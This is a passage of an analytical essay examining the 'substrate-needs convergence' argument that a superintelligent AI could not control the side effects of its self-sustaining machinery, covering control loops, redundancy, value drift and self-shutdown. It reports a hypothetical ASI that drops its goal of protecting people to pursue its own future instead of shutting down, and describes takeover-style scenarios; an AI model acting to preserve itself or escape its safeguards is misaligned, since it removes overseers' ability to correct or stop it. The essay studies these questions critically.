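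A well-behaved ASI would refuse to help such people, but they could use a different one. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make an openly available model much more helpful to someone trying to cause a pandemic. Nielsen argues that controlling an ASI doesn't alone make us safe from what it makes possible. He thinks alignment research may even increase the danger, because it makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development.

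That last claim holds only if dangerous abilities spread faster than defences against them. Nielsen grants that societies have usually dealt with the problems of new technology as they arose, and that ASIs would also help with defence. But by his argument, an AI that protects people from other AIs must also protect them from what other people learn to do with AIs, and those people may look ordinary until they act.

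Nielsen would rather strengthen institutions and defences across society than concentrate power in AI companies. Such defences can reduce how much a guardian has to watch. For example, if the air in every building were clean enough to stop a new disease from spreading, the guardian would have less need to know what everyone was doing at home.

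## Could an AI protect people from the side effects of its own existence?

An ASI could stop every rival machine and every would-be terrorist and still kill people by accident. It would need power stations, mines and factories to keep running, and these would change the air, water and soil that people depend on. A garrison whose latrines are slowly fouling the city's wells has the same problem on a small scale, but the soldiers can dig new latrines. According to substrate-needs convergence, no ASI could keep its side effects within limits that people can survive, even if its goal were to protect them.

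### Nine steps

Petillo's summary of Landry's theory, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, breaks the argument into nine steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. No system can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on everything around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that even an ASI can't foresee.
3. Some of those effects will be new parts that favour growth more than the ASI intended.
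4. Selection favours these parts over the ones that serve the ASI's original goals.
5. To preserve the original goals against selection, the ASI would need more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that serve their own needs most efficiently therefore gradually replace the rest.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machinery has a competitive advantage over living things.
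9. So the ASI will eventually expand until it destroys all biological life, whatever goals its builders gave it.

The opening claims are fairly safe. Sensors pick up only part of what happens, tools can change only part of it, and every model leaves something out. The variation in step 3 might come from a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a memory chip, but Petillo also counts code that the machinery learns, new arrangements of hardware and new connections between old parts. Some parts then favour growth, and he compares these to cancers. The immune system suppresses most cells that turn cancerous, but a few escape and kill the patient. Petillo leaves open whether an ASI would do better than an immune system because it is intelligent, or worse because it is so large and complicated.

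Dakara, a commenter on Petillo's summary, doubted that selection is so decisive. Selection favours having children, yet people have fewer in this century than in the last, so a species can go against selection for a while. But a century is only a few human generations, and machine parts might be replaced much faster.

Petillo's evidence for step 7 is that making silicon wafers requires temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. But people already work safely in the factories that make them, so the danger comes from machinery that keeps spreading beyond its buildings. Dakara suggested that an ASI could avoid the conflict by leaving for a distant galaxy. Remmelt Ellen, who has written about the theory, had answered a similar suggestion by comparing the machinery to an invasive species in Australia, which can't decide as a population to move to another island. Some of the machinery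 might leave, but whatever stayed would have the Earth's resources to itself.

That answer assumes that the ASI can't control its own parts, which step 5 is supposed to establish. If step 5 is false, an ASI could notice the growth-oriented parts and remove them. Petillo, Ellen and several critics all regard this step as the main point of disagreement.

### What control can reach

Ellen describes control as a loop in which a system detects an effect, models it, simulates what might happen next, evaluates the possibilities and corrects the effect. Suppose an ASI cools a data centre with river water, and one of its pumps starts leaking a solvent. The ASI has to detect the solvent, model where it is going, simulate what will happen if it closes a valve or does nothing, evaluate those results against its goals, and close the valve. It then has to test the water again to see whether that worked.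 Without a sensor for this solvent, the ASI can't start the loop.

Selection can happen without any of these stages. Suppose the solvent kills the algae that clog the pumps. Leaky pumps then break down less often than watertight ones, and if the maintenance system orders more of whichever pumps last longest, the leaky design will gradually replace the watertight one. Nobody decided to poison the river, and the maintenance records show only that the newer pumps are more reliable.

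Premise 5 rests on this imbalance, since any physical effect can influence which parts survive, whether or not anyone measures it, while an ASI can control only the effects that pass through the whole control loop. Ellen concludes that an ASI could intervene in only a tiny part of the selection acting on its components, and that this part would shrink as it added more components. Ashby's law of requisite variety similarly implies that a guardian with too few responses can't counter every disturbance.

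However, selection also requires that the pumps differ, that the difference affects how many of them survive or get ordered, and that new pumps inherit it. If the factory builds every pump from the same approved drawing and tests each one for leaks, a leaky pump may outlast its neighbours, but no new pumps will inherit its leak. Selection can work through anything in the river, but the leaky design can spread only through the factory, so a guardian can stop it there.

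An ASI would have many such gates. *Lenses of Control*, Petillo's follow-up to his summary, points out that an ASI's components would learn different things in different places and affect each other as they learned. Every component that could rewrite itself would be a small factory. The ASI could reduce the number of gates by letting fewer components learn, but Petillo thinks an AI that couldn't learn wouldn't be very useful. That may be true of the ASI as a whole, but it is less obvious that its pumps would need to learn to be useful.

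### Prediction and control

Petillo's main support for premise 5 is an argument about prediction. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, because the molecules' movements average out. They can't predict the paths of three stars orbiting each other far ahead, because a small error in measuring the stars' positions grows exponentially. If the error doubles every day, predicting ten days further ahead takes measurements about a thousand times as accurate, and thirty days further takes about a billion times the accuracy. Petillo suspects that the world an ASI would have to manage is more like the stars than the gas.

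Petillo develops this in *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian*, which offers three pictures of an advanced AI. If we picture a clever robot, we may expect it to avoid trouble by flying off into space. If we picture a puppet-master with swarms of machines and factories, we expect it to use the Earth's resources, but we also expect its machines to obey it. Petillo thinks a self-sufficient AI would be more like Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who predicts the course of history and steers it with small nudges. Seldon can do this because the chaos in Asimov's galaxy averages out, as it does in a gas. Petillo argues that in the real world, small nudges would be too weak to keep events on course, and stronger ones would have even more unintended effects.

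But a guardian can control something that it can't predict. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on someone's palm will be leaning a minute from now, because every small tilt grows. With practice, people can still keep it upright by seeing each tilt early and moving their hand faster than the broom falls. Growing errors limit how far ahead a guardian can plan, but they make control impossible only if they grow faster than the guardian can correct them, as with the cart whose brake was weaker than the wind.

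One critic objected that chaos comes in degrees, and that an ASI would be closer to the puppet-master than to Seldon. Petillo accepted this as a reasonable point of disagreement, but asked whether the chaos would stay within narrow limits when an ASI had to predict the long-term effects of releasing a new technology, including how the changed world would alter the ASI's own learning and values. This example supports him better than the stars do, because the technology might be everywhere by the time the ASI learned the results, and the ASI might not be able to undo the release.

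### Crashes and consequences

Petillo thinks his critics often look at the wrong kind of failure. His *Lenses of Control* distinguishes two views of control. In *wide-to-narrow* control, a designer who understands the general situation picks a goal and builds something to achieve it, and the error is the difference between what the thing does and what it should have done. In *narrow-to-wide* control, the designer understands only a small part of the world and has to manage everything the invention goes on to change outside that part.

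Jet planes illustrate both kinds of control. Engineers have mostly succeeded at wide-to-narrow control, which includes preventing crashes, but have put much less effort into narrow-to-wide control, which would mean limiting the harm jets do to society and steering the technology in better directions. Some of these wider effects have probably also influenced the engineers, for example by drawing them into military work. An ASI that never crashed a plane could still fail at narrow-to-wide control, and the theory is mostly about such failures.

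Petillo adds that the wider task has no natural boundary. To predict the results of releasing a new technology, an ASI would have to model the whole world, including itself and the model it was running. It could use a simpler model, but it would have to accept some errors.

But jets are weak evidence that narrow-to-wide control is impossible, because engineers have hardly tried it. When people do try, they sometimes succeed. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as safe gases for refrigerators, not knowing they would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Scientists worked out the danger in the 1970s, governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. People didn't need to foresee the damage because it built up slowly enough for them to find it and stop it.

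This was partly luck. The chemist Paul Crutzen later pointed out that if industry had used bromine compounds instead, the damage would probably have become catastrophic before scientists knew enough to identify the cause. Without much better tests, an ASI that introduced thousands of new materials a year would depend even more on luck.

### Petillo's formula

Petillo later compressed the dilemma into a formula:

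y = xᵃ − xᵇ.

Here x is the AI's capability and y is its effect on the world, where positive is good. The exponent a is how fast the power of the AI's control system grows with capability, and b is how fast the surface it has to control grows. Petillo assumes that nobody is directing the AI towards bad ends, so the formula doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

If a is 1 and b is 1.2, an AI with a capability of 10 has an effect of 10 − 15.8, or about −5.8. If we swap the exponents, the effect is about +5.8.

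| Capability (x) | Effect if a = 1 and b = 1.2 | Effect if a = 1.2 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −5.8 | +5.8 |
| 100 | −151 | +151 |

When b is larger than a, the AI does good only while its capability is below 1, and with these exponents the effect never rises above about 0.07. Petillo's argument therefore needs two premises: that b is larger than a, and that an AI with capability below 1 is too weak to do anything important, such as stopping others from building dangerous AIs. Someone who imagines an ASI with superb security denies the first premise, and someone who imagines an ASI that does only a few safe things denies the second.

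The formula doesn't support either premise. It derives a conclusion about the fate of the world from an assumption about exponents, and a critic who assumes the opposite gets the opposite conclusion. Petillo presented both premises as factual claims but said he wasn't sure what would prove them. He had seen writing that related them to control theory but found the logic too complex to follow at the time.

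The formula also assumes that control and the surface to be controlled are equal at a capability of 1. Suppose instead that control starts out p times as strong as it needs to be, so that

y = pxᵃ − xᵇ.

With exponents of 1 and 1.2, the effect is then positive up to a capability of p⁵. That limit is 32 if control starts out twice as strong as it needs to be, and 100,000 if it starts out ten times as strong. So even if the surface grows faster than control, an ASI could do a lot of good before it became dangerous. But it would have to stop growing before it reached the limit, and we can't tell from the algebra whether the limit is above or below the capability we need, because that depends on how real machines behave.

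Landry argued similarly, without the algebra, that a more powerful ASI needs a more powerful control system, but that this system is also part of the machinery and so adds side effects of its own. He compared an ASI trying to contain its own effects to a nuclear bomb trying to contain its own explosion because it "wants to" and is "aligned".

The comparison to a bomb assumes that an ASI's effects would spread as quickly and violently as an explosion. A nuclear reactor also splits atoms, but engineers can control it because they design the reaction to change slowly enough for them to adjust it. Reactors occasionally melt down, so this design doesn't guarantee control, but it shows that something can release enormous power and still be controllable. The bomb and the reactor differ mostly in how fast they run, and an ASI that cared about people would have a reason to run slowly.

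### Which effects are lethal?

Nobody in the dispute thinks an ASI could control all its effects, but it doesn't follow that it would fail to control the lethal ones. A cook can turn off the gas without being able to control most of what happens in the kitchen, such as where each crumb lands.

Suppose an ASI's machinery has a million kinds of effect on the world, and the ASI can control only 1% of them, or 10,000. If 50 kinds could kill everyone, 10,000 is more than enough to include all 50. The argument works only if lethal effects are among those the ASI can't control. Premises 1 and 2 are about effects in general, so they don't establish this.

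If the ASI chose its 10,000 effects at random, it would have essentially no chance of covering all 50 lethal ones, so its success depends on how well it can tell which effects are lethal. If it has a 99% chance of recognising each lethal effect, independently of the others, it recognises all 50 about 60% of the time. At 99.9%, it recognises them all about 95% of the time. A missed effect wouldn't necessarily kill anyone, because it would also have to grow large enough without being noticed as it grew. But these figures show why defenders of the theory emphasise the problem of recognition so much.

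Selection makes the problem harder because growth-oriented parts can harm people without having hostile goals. The leaky pumps spread because they resist algae, whether or not the solvent also kills people. An ASI that looked only for hostile goals would miss them.

### Missing bolts

The defender who wrote about the Boeing door gave the theory's best answer to this point. He distinguished modelling the relevant parts of the world correctly from knowing which parts are relevant. He thought the boundary between relevant and irrelevant details could be too complicated to know in advance, and that adding more layers of control wouldn't help. He asked whether Boeing's managers should try to control all their workers' girlfriends if a worker's bad morning can cause an accident.

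The defender also argued that an ASI would differ from earlier engineering projects. Engineers usually learn more about a machine over time, which makes it easier to control. But an ASI would also be learning, and it would keep facing situations that nobody had met before, so he didn't expect the number of relevant unknowns to ever fall.

The managers don't need a list of everything that might distract a worker, which nobody could write anyway. Distractions affect the passengers only through the bolts the worker forgets. Whether the cause is a text message, a quarrel or a hangover, an inspector who checks the bolts before the aircraft leaves the factory will catch the mistake.

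The defender could reply that the inspector may make mistakes too, and he did imagine one who forgot to check the door. Boeing's safety procedures did fail, but at a point where engineers already knew what to check. The accident is good evidence that people make mistakes in checking, which is a different problem from not knowing what to check.

An ASI's situation would be worse in one respect. Engineers know which bolts hold a door on because they designed the door, but nobody designed the biosphere, and we know only some of what it depends on. Before the 1970s, nobody suspected that refrigerators might damage the ozone layer. An ASI could reduce this difficulty by monitoring the conditions people need instead of trying to trace every possible cause of harm. It would still have to know what those conditions were and detect changes early enough to act.

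### Some minds in some worlds

Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong commenter, raised the most general objection. He said that whether an intelligent system, or a society of them, can model and manage something seems to depend on the mind and the world in question. He was confident that one could describe simple imaginary worlds in which control succeeds, and he asked what about the real world would make every possible mind fail, no matter how good its control theory or how well it could monitor and intervene.

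Ellen replied that selection and control are fundamentally unequal, because selection acts on far more effects than control can reach. He said anyone who disagreed would first have to show that the selection pushing machinery towards lethal effects was simple enough for the machinery to model within its own hardware, since it would need such a model to correct those effects.

Throughout the debate, defenders of the claim that an ASI can't be controlled ask critics to show that control would work, while critics ask defenders to show that it couldn't. The defenders' request reverses the burden of proof, because someone who claims that a thing is impossible has to rule out every way of doing it. A critic needs only to point to a way that hasn't been ruled out. For policy, the burden might reasonably fall on whoever wants to build an ASI, as *Lenses of Control* recommends. But that is a rule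 for deciding what to do when we don't know whether control is possible, and it isn't evidence that control is impossible.

It is easy to build one of Porter's imaginary worlds. Suppose that m new growth-oriented parts appear in an ASI's machinery every day, that each existing one makes r copies of itself a day on average, and that inspectors find and remove a fraction c of them. If there are n such parts, the number changes each day by

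m + (r − c)n.

If m is 5, r is 0.1 and c is 0.3, the number of stray parts settles at 5/0.2 = 25. New ones keep appearing, but the inspectors remove them as fast as they arrive, and 25 may do no harm. If c is only 0.05, the number keeps growing and eventually doubles every two weeks. So selection overwhelms control in this world only if the parts copy themselves faster than the inspectors remove them, regardless of how many other effects the inspectors fail to control.

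A defender could reply that selection would favor any parts the inspectors missed. Suppose one new part in a thousand is invisible to them. With five new parts a day, an invisible one appears about every 200 days, and since nobody removes it, its descendants increase by 10% a day. After about 145 days there are a million of them. The machinery ends up full of invisible parts even if the inspectors do an excellent job with the parts they can see.

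But a million parts need metal and electricity. Even if inspectors can't identify the parts, they can notice that some power is missing and cut off the supply. To survive, the parts would have to hide their effects as well as themselves, and effects big enough to kill everyone are hard to hide. The defender would have to show that such effects could stay hidden, or that people would notice them too late to stop them.

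Porter also argued that an intelligent species can restrain itself even when it would gain by not doing so, since India's Hindu majority has refused to eat cows for many generations. Ellen replied that machines would need almost perfect restraint, because people who eat meat stop growing at adult size, but machines that took what they wanted from us could keep adding to themselves.

That is a fair reply to the example. Some Indians do eat beef, and there are still plenty of cows, because a few people can eat only a limited amount. A few parts of an ASI could do far more damage if nothing stopped them from multiplying. But not every part has to restrain itself, as long as the inspectors can remove the ones that don't.

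### What would hold an ASI back?

An obvious objection to the theory is that it seems to apply to people too. We can't foresee all our effects either, and people who expand their power at the expense of nature often benefit. In *Lenses of Control*, Petillo answers that people depend on the natural world, so they suffer when they damage it, which gives them a lasting reason to stop. An ASI made of silicon and steel would have no such reason, because it could prosper on a planet without plants or oxygen.

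Dakara replied that people and ASIs both face pressures towards destruction, but that an ASI would have restraints of its own, in its values and its security systems. The theory counts against building an ASI only if our dependence on nature is strong enough to save us and the ASI's values and security are too weak to restrain it. Dakara found neither claim obvious.

Petillo agreed that the relative strength of these forces was a real point of disagreement, and he granted that an ASI could probably build security that would defeat human hackers. He wanted to show readers the kind of challenge such security would face, so that people could investigate the strengths rigorously instead of assuming an answer. The page that introduces his series, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, describes the theory as making a much stronger claim, that it is "impossible in principle" to build a self-sufficient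 machine ecosystem compatible with biological life.

Dependence is also a less reliable restraint than Petillo suggests. It gives people a reason to protect something only if they depend on it and notice the damage in time. People wiped out the dodo without suffering much for it. They have also gone to great trouble to save the giant panda, which they could live without, because they care about it. So values can protect something when dependence doesn't. But dependence keeps working if people stop caring, whereas an ASI whose values changed might have nothing else to hold it back.

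Dakara suggested that an ASI could build a mechanism to disable itself if its existence stopped being safe for people. Petillo described a similar possibility, in which an ASI refuses to automate certain tasks so that it always needs people to keep it running. The theory is about machinery that can sustain itself, so it would not apply to such an ASI. If only people could make one vital component, any part of the machinery that harmed them would eventually cut off its own supply of that component.

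Petillo replied that somebody else would then build an AI without the handicap, and that AI would make the safe one irrelevant. If the safe one tried to prevent this, it would face a trade-off between power and integrity. But the danger would then come from the ASI's competitors rather than its own side effects. An ASI that could keep others from building rivals, or a treaty that did the same, would remove the objection.

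A guardian that discovered it was dangerous could also shut itself down, as the commenter with the werewolf story proposed. Petillo thought the result would depend on how far it had already spread. If it was still in a laboratory, it might only have to persuade its operators that building an ASI was a terrible idea. If its machinery already covered the world, a shutdown could make things worse, because the parts that were hardest to switch off would be the only ones left.

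### The missing proof

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* reports that some researchers consider the theory provable, but Petillo sets out only to show that it is plausible. He says that a proof of premise 5 is beyond the scope of his post. When a reader asked for a link to such a proof, Ellen didn't give one. He asked whether the reader would recognise a proof written in unfamiliar notation, and said there was no point in moving on to the formal reasoning until people had understood the outline of the argument. In his experience, understanding it took them at least a fifth as much time as he spent explaining it.

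Ellen was understandably tired of quick dismissals, but readers can't check a proof they haven't seen. Difficult proofs usually persuade people because experts can go through them line by line, even if it takes years. Petillo later mentioned that someone else was working on a proof, which would have to specify details that his own posts left open.

Landry came closest to a proof in the discussion when he appealed to a theorem in computer science. He said no program can predict, even approximately and in a useful amount of time, whether an arbitrary program has some abstract property. Since an ASI is a program and being aligned is a property, he concluded that nobody, including the ASI itself, could predict whether it would stay aligned.

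This resembles Rice's theorem, which also came up in the discussion of *The Control Problem*. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide correctly, for *every* program, whether it has that property. For example, no program can tell in every case whether another one will ever print the word "raid". The theorem in its usual form doesn't cover approximate answers or whether an answer can be reached in a useful amount of time.

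Under Rice's theorem, we can also be certain about some particular programs. A program whose only instruction is "print 5" will never print "raid". Engineers deal with the theorem by writing programs simple enough to check, and an ASI could do the same with its most important parts. Landry objected that an ASI counts as the general case because nobody can predict what it will learn. But a system that learns can still have fixed limits on what it does. The filter that keeps a cart away from a cliff works whatever the driver has learnt, as long as the filter can override her.

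A proof of premise 5 would have to define the machinery and how its parts vary, specify which effects are lethal, and show that for any possible controller, selection eventually produces one of those effects. It would also have to establish how long this takes, since an effect that takes billions of years to arrive has no practical importance. Petillo's formula assumes the crucial inequality. Some related mathematical work from 2025 doesn't supply the missing proof either. Perrier's illustration of control theory is about updates during an AI's training, and the theorem by Virgo and colleagues assumes an agent that already stays within its good set.

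A simulation would be easier to produce than a proof. It could vary how often machines are copied and inspected to find when the growth-oriented parts take over. The model with the inspectors is a very small example. Like it, larger simulations could show how fast or how well hidden those parts would have to be to take over, but they couldn't show that control fails in every case, because their designers would have to choose the rates.

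Porter thought Ellen's arguments might show that making a safe ASI was impossible in practice, but not logically impossible. He said that in Ellen's place, he would use them to argue that the project was unwise. Ellen answered that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. Ellen is right, but showing that safe ASI is impossible in practice requires empirical evidence, such as how quickly machine parts change, how many of the changes get copied, and how often inspectors miss them.

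## Could an AI remain a reliable guardian indefinitely?

A guardian can protect its charge today even if it fails to do so next year. Defenders of substrate-needs convergence ask whether an AI's protection would last. According to *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, researchers usually assume that four things must go well, including choosing acceptable goals for an AI and finding a reliable way to instil them. The theory adds a fifth condition, that an initially safe AI must stay safe as it grows and over the long term.

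One reader suspected that any proof of eventual failure would rely on infinite time, in which everything possible happens sooner or later. Petillo replied that the theory was about periods short enough to matter. The distinction is important because a guardian that is bound to fail eventually may still last longer than anyone needs.

### Small risks and long periods

A guardian with a 1% chance of failing each century will probably outlive everyone who built it. But its chance of lasting 100 centuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of lasting 1,000 is about one in 23,000.

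Now imagine that the guardian keeps improving, so that its chance of failing halves each century, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on. These chances never add up to more than 2%, and the guardian has about a 98% chance of never failing at all. In general, if pₖ is the chance of failing in century k after surviving all the earlier ones, the chance of never failing is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Suppose pₙ is the chance that the guardian fails in century n, given that it hasn't failed before. As long as failure isn't certain in any one century, the chance of never failing is above zero exactly when p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … adds up to a finite number. Permanent protection therefore requires risks that fall fast enough. A risk of 1% in the first century, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on falls too slowly, because the total grows without limit.

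| Chance of failing in century k | Lasts 100 centuries | Lasts 10,000 centuries | Never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every century | 37% | Practically zero | Zero |
| 1% divided by k | 95% | 91% | Zero |
| 1%, halving each century | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The guardian in the middle row is certain to fail eventually, but the chance that it hasn't yet failed stays above half for about 10³⁰ centuries, far longer than the universe's current age of about 140 million centuries.

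The risk from outside dangers may not fall at all. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which argues that advanced AI could keep some features of society stable for millions of years, cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of ending or permanently crippling civilisation this century. If that risk stayed constant and nobody acted to reduce it, civilisation would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. So people who accept a guardian that may one day fail are not giving up permanent safety. A commenter in a later debate about the theory argued that competent ASIs could lower the yearly risk fast enough to keep the total risk acceptable, and doubted that humans were doing so.

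### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers lower failure rates mainly by having several parts do the same job. In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann published a method for building reliable machines out of unreliable parts. Three copies of a part do the same calculation, and a voter passes on the majority answer. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The voter can fail too, so von Neumann also copied the voters. He showed that repeated three-way votes can keep errors from building up only if each voter fails less than one time in six.

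A guardian is more reliable with several safeguards that can each prevent a disaster alone. If three such safeguards each fail 1% of the time, independently, all three fail together one time in a million. But suppose there is also a 0.1% chance of something that disables all three, such as a power cut or a mistake in a design they share. The total chance of failure is then about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so a fourth safeguard with the same vulnerability would hardly reduce it.

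On its first flight in 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket had two computers to track its position, in case one failed. Both ran the same software, which couldn't handle a number larger than it had been designed for. The backup failed first, the main computer failed in the same way a fraction of a second later, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

Redundancy also depends on repair. If three safeguards each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, and someone replaces the failed ones every year, the chance that all three fail in the same year at least once in a century is about 0.01%. If nobody notices the failures, the chance that all three are broken by the end of the century is about 25%. So a safeguard is much more dangerous if it can fail without setting off an alarm.

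Adding more AIs to police each other can increase the risk of catastrophe. *“Redundant” AI alignment* models a group of AIs of varying capability, each of which might go out of control. In one simple case, the others can shut down an out-of-control AI unless it is the most capable in the group, so catastrophe happens only if the most capable AI goes out of control. Suppose each AI's capability is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and its percentage chance of going out of control equals its capability. A single AI then brings a 5.5% chance of catastrophe, but a group of ten brings about 9.5%, because the most capable of ten is usually more capable than one picked at random. Under this shutdown rule, adding AIs reduces the risk only if more capable AIs are less likely to go out of control.

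### Redundancy in a machine that learns

Porter thought a superintelligence might keep a society stable for aeons. It could use so many redundant safeguards that nothing would go wrong unless they all failed at once. Ellen replied that this works for systems like aircraft software, where conditions are fairly stable and engineers know what they have to keep safe. But an advanced AI would keep changing its code and hardware, and he didn't think the original safeguards could contain functions that nobody had foreseen.

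A defender of the theory raised a similar problem in a comment on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. Engineers can correct errors in single bits with great confidence, but the defender asked how completely they could define and correct the errors of a large neural network or a whole automated economy.

Some kinds of redundancy fail when every copy has the same fault. A vote catches a copy that disagrees with the others, but if an ASI teaches all its copies the same bad lesson, they will agree and the vote will detect nothing. Reliability can also depend on stable conditions. Software that had worked well on the Ariane 4 rocket failed on Ariane 5, which flew a different path.

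Dakara proposed a design that avoids this problem. An ASI would divide itself into 100 parts, and only one of them would learn each new thing. That part could suggest a plan, but the ASI would act on it only if the other 99 agreed. If the plan was to turn the universe into paperclips, they would know that the first part had gone wrong, delete it and replace it with a fresh one.

Dakara's design keeps a majority that the new lesson can't have corrupted, so Ellen's reply doesn't rule out redundancy in a machine that learns. But the design protects against corrupted goals much better than against honest mistakes, because the 99 parts would have to judge a plan without the knowledge behind it. They would reject the paperclips, but they might approve a useful new refrigerant without realising that it would damage the ozone layer.

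Dakara also suggested that an ASI could test its security in 10,000 simulations, each covering 100,000 years. If none ended in a breach, the ASI could be 95% confident that the chance of a breach in each simulation was below about three in 10,000. But that estimate applies to the real world only if the simulations resemble it, and a false assumption built into all of them would be another shared cause.

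In 2025, a defender of the theory compared safe control of such a machine to perpetual motion. A machine that keeps learning moves through a vast number of possible states. The defender suggested that if only a tiny fraction of its possible paths are safe, it will eventually take an unsafe one.

An AI that wandered at random would eventually reach an unsafe state, because unsafe states far outnumber safe ones. But a cart near a cliff can also reach many more unsafe places than safe ones, and a driver with a good enough brake can keep it out of them. The comparison with perpetual motion is also weak. A perpetual motion machine is impossible because it would have to keep doing work without outside energy, whereas a guardian can use outside power to find and repair its faults for as long as the supply lasts. The defender accepted that no real machine would run for ever and was more concerned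 with the next few hundred years. Over that period, reliability depends on how often the machine goes wrong and how quickly something corrects it.

### Keeping the values intact

*AGI and Lock-in* describes in detail how an AI's values might last. Written rules preserve values badly because they leave too much open to interpretation. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a new technology. But an institution could store a whole artificial mind that understood the institution's goals, and start it up whenever a hard question arose.

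A stored mind is a long string of bits, and bits sometimes flip by accident. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a calculation that uses an error rate for ordinary computer memory. At that rate, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would pick up about 120,000 wrong bits a day. If a machine keeps five copies of every bit and resets all five to the majority value once a day, the chance that even one bit goes permanently wrong in a billion years is only about 0.01%. The institution could keep a set of these copies in each of five places. Even if each place had a 0.1% chance of a disaster every day, the chance of losing all five sets at once in a billion years would be only about 0.04%, provided the institution replaced any lost set within a day.

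These figures assume that the errors and disasters are independent, and that somebody keeps the power on and makes new hardware. A worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy every copy.

Even perfect storage wouldn't stop an AI's values from changing. An AI has to learn about the world to act in it. If its values are spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be, learning can change them even when every circuit works correctly. The concepts in its goals may also shift. For example, an AI that protects "people" may one day have to decide whether a digital copy of somebody's brain is a person.

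*AGI and Lock-in* suggests several ways to deal with this drift. An institution could often reset its AIs to a version it had tested. For an important decision, it could run several copies of the original mind, give them the facts in different orders and let them argue. AIs that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. Tools for reading an AI's internal workings might also reveal a change of goals before the AI acted on it.

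All these measures could fail if the AIs share a flaw in their reasoning. One critic imagined a society devoted to producing happiness, in which an AI finds a convincing argument for a design that would produce twice as much. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a weakness that all the society's AIs share, so fresh copies accept it too. An institution could guard against this by forbidding its AIs to think about philosophy, or by halting all progress. This might keep its values stable, but it would also preserve any mistakes its founders made.

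*AGI and Lock-in* claims that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build one. It assumes that engineers have learned to give AIs at least roughly the goals they intend, and that the institution has no serious military or economic rival. Under those assumptions, it concludes that the institution could, more likely than not, eliminate internal drift, though it acknowledges that it has no argument ruling out every source of drift.

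The commenter who hoped that ASIs could lower their own risks suggested another way to keep values stable, which is to make them useful to the ASIs that hold them. A powerful ASI can't be sure it will stay powerful, so it might support rights for every individual, however weak, in case it later needs those rights itself. Those rights could cover humans too.

A defender of the theory replied that machines would learn to meet their own needs long before they met ours, and that even a small group of machines that ignored our rights could kill us. The ASIs might also insure themselves without including us. When the English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215, its best-known promises protected free men and left out the many peasants who weren't free.

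### Lasting values and lasting people

An ASI could keep its instruction to protect people intact and still poison their river. Ellen's argument is mostly about effects like this, which no stored goal covers. *AGI and Lock-in* makes a useful reply to part of it. Biological evolution depends on copying mistakes, which error correction can almost eliminate, and supervisors who test machinery often would probably notice a fault that was multiplying. But if a factory adopts a leaky pump because it lasts longer, error correction will preserve the leak in every copy.

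The institution described in *AGI and Lock-in* would also be much harder to destroy than the people it might be guarding. It could survive a pandemic because it doesn't run on biological hardware, and it could recover from the loss of a data centre using copies stored elsewhere. People who die in a pandemic can't be restored this way. So a guardian might last for a million years with its values intact, even if everyone it was protecting died within the first thousand.

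### If the guardian foresees its own failure

The commenter who told the werewolf story thought that an aligned ASI would shut itself down if it foresaw that it would become dangerous, because it would want what people wanted.

Landry objected that the ASI might have other goals, such as its own future or building better ASIs. Once it realised it couldn't stay aligned with people, it might drop that goal and pursue the others.

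An ASI that cared about people wouldn't stop caring just because it couldn't protect them forever. Parents who learn that they are dying usually look for someone else to raise their children. But Landry is right that some concern for people isn't enough for the argument to work. The ASI has to care about them more than about anything it would lose by shutting down.

Drift makes this harder because the ASI would have to detect it with a mind that may already have drifted. A regent who has grown fond of power will easily find reasons why the young king isn't ready to rule. The ASI should therefore commit itself early, while it can still trust its own judgement. It could set a date for its shutdown, or build separate systems that turn it off if they detect certain kinds of harm. Dakara imagined an ASI that spends 20 years giving people technology to help them survive and then destroys itself.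 Landry answered that even those 20 years would carry some risk, though 20 years without the ASI would too.

Unlike a dying parent, an ASI can hand its role over to a copy of itself from before its values began to drift, if that drift is the only danger. This won't help if the danger comes from machinery it has already released.

An AI guardian could also stay in place but stop rebuilding itself. Dakara argued that a simpler ASI with a fixed design would be easier to monitor, and redundancy works best for fixed designs. But a fixed guardian would face changing threats. The land walls of Constantinople, built in the fifth century, kept attackers out for about a thousand years, until the Ottomans brought large cannon in 1453. A guardian that never changes can last only if it is strong enough to begin with or can stop people from inventing better weapons.

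If the ASI leaves, people lose its protection. Suppose that people without a guardian face a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, and that the ASI reduces this to 0.02%. The ASI also adds its own risk of going wrong, which starts at 0.01% a year and doubles every ten years. Staying is safer until that added risk reaches 0.18%, after about 42 years. If people learn in the meantime to keep the outside risk down to 0.05% by themselves, the ASI should leave after about 16 years.

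But people who have relied on an ASI for decades may have let their own defences decay. If they would face a 1% risk each year without it, they are safer with it for about 66 years, by which time the yearly risk with it has also reached 1%. A caring ASI that expected to fail would therefore have to start teaching people to manage without it long before it left.

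## Which outcomes would an AI have to control to keep people safe?

A guardian that only has to control some outcomes needs to know which ones. City guards can learn this from long experience of raiders, but nobody has comparable experience with a very capable AI. Researchers have therefore tried to list these outcomes in advance, in terms precise enough for a machine to follow.

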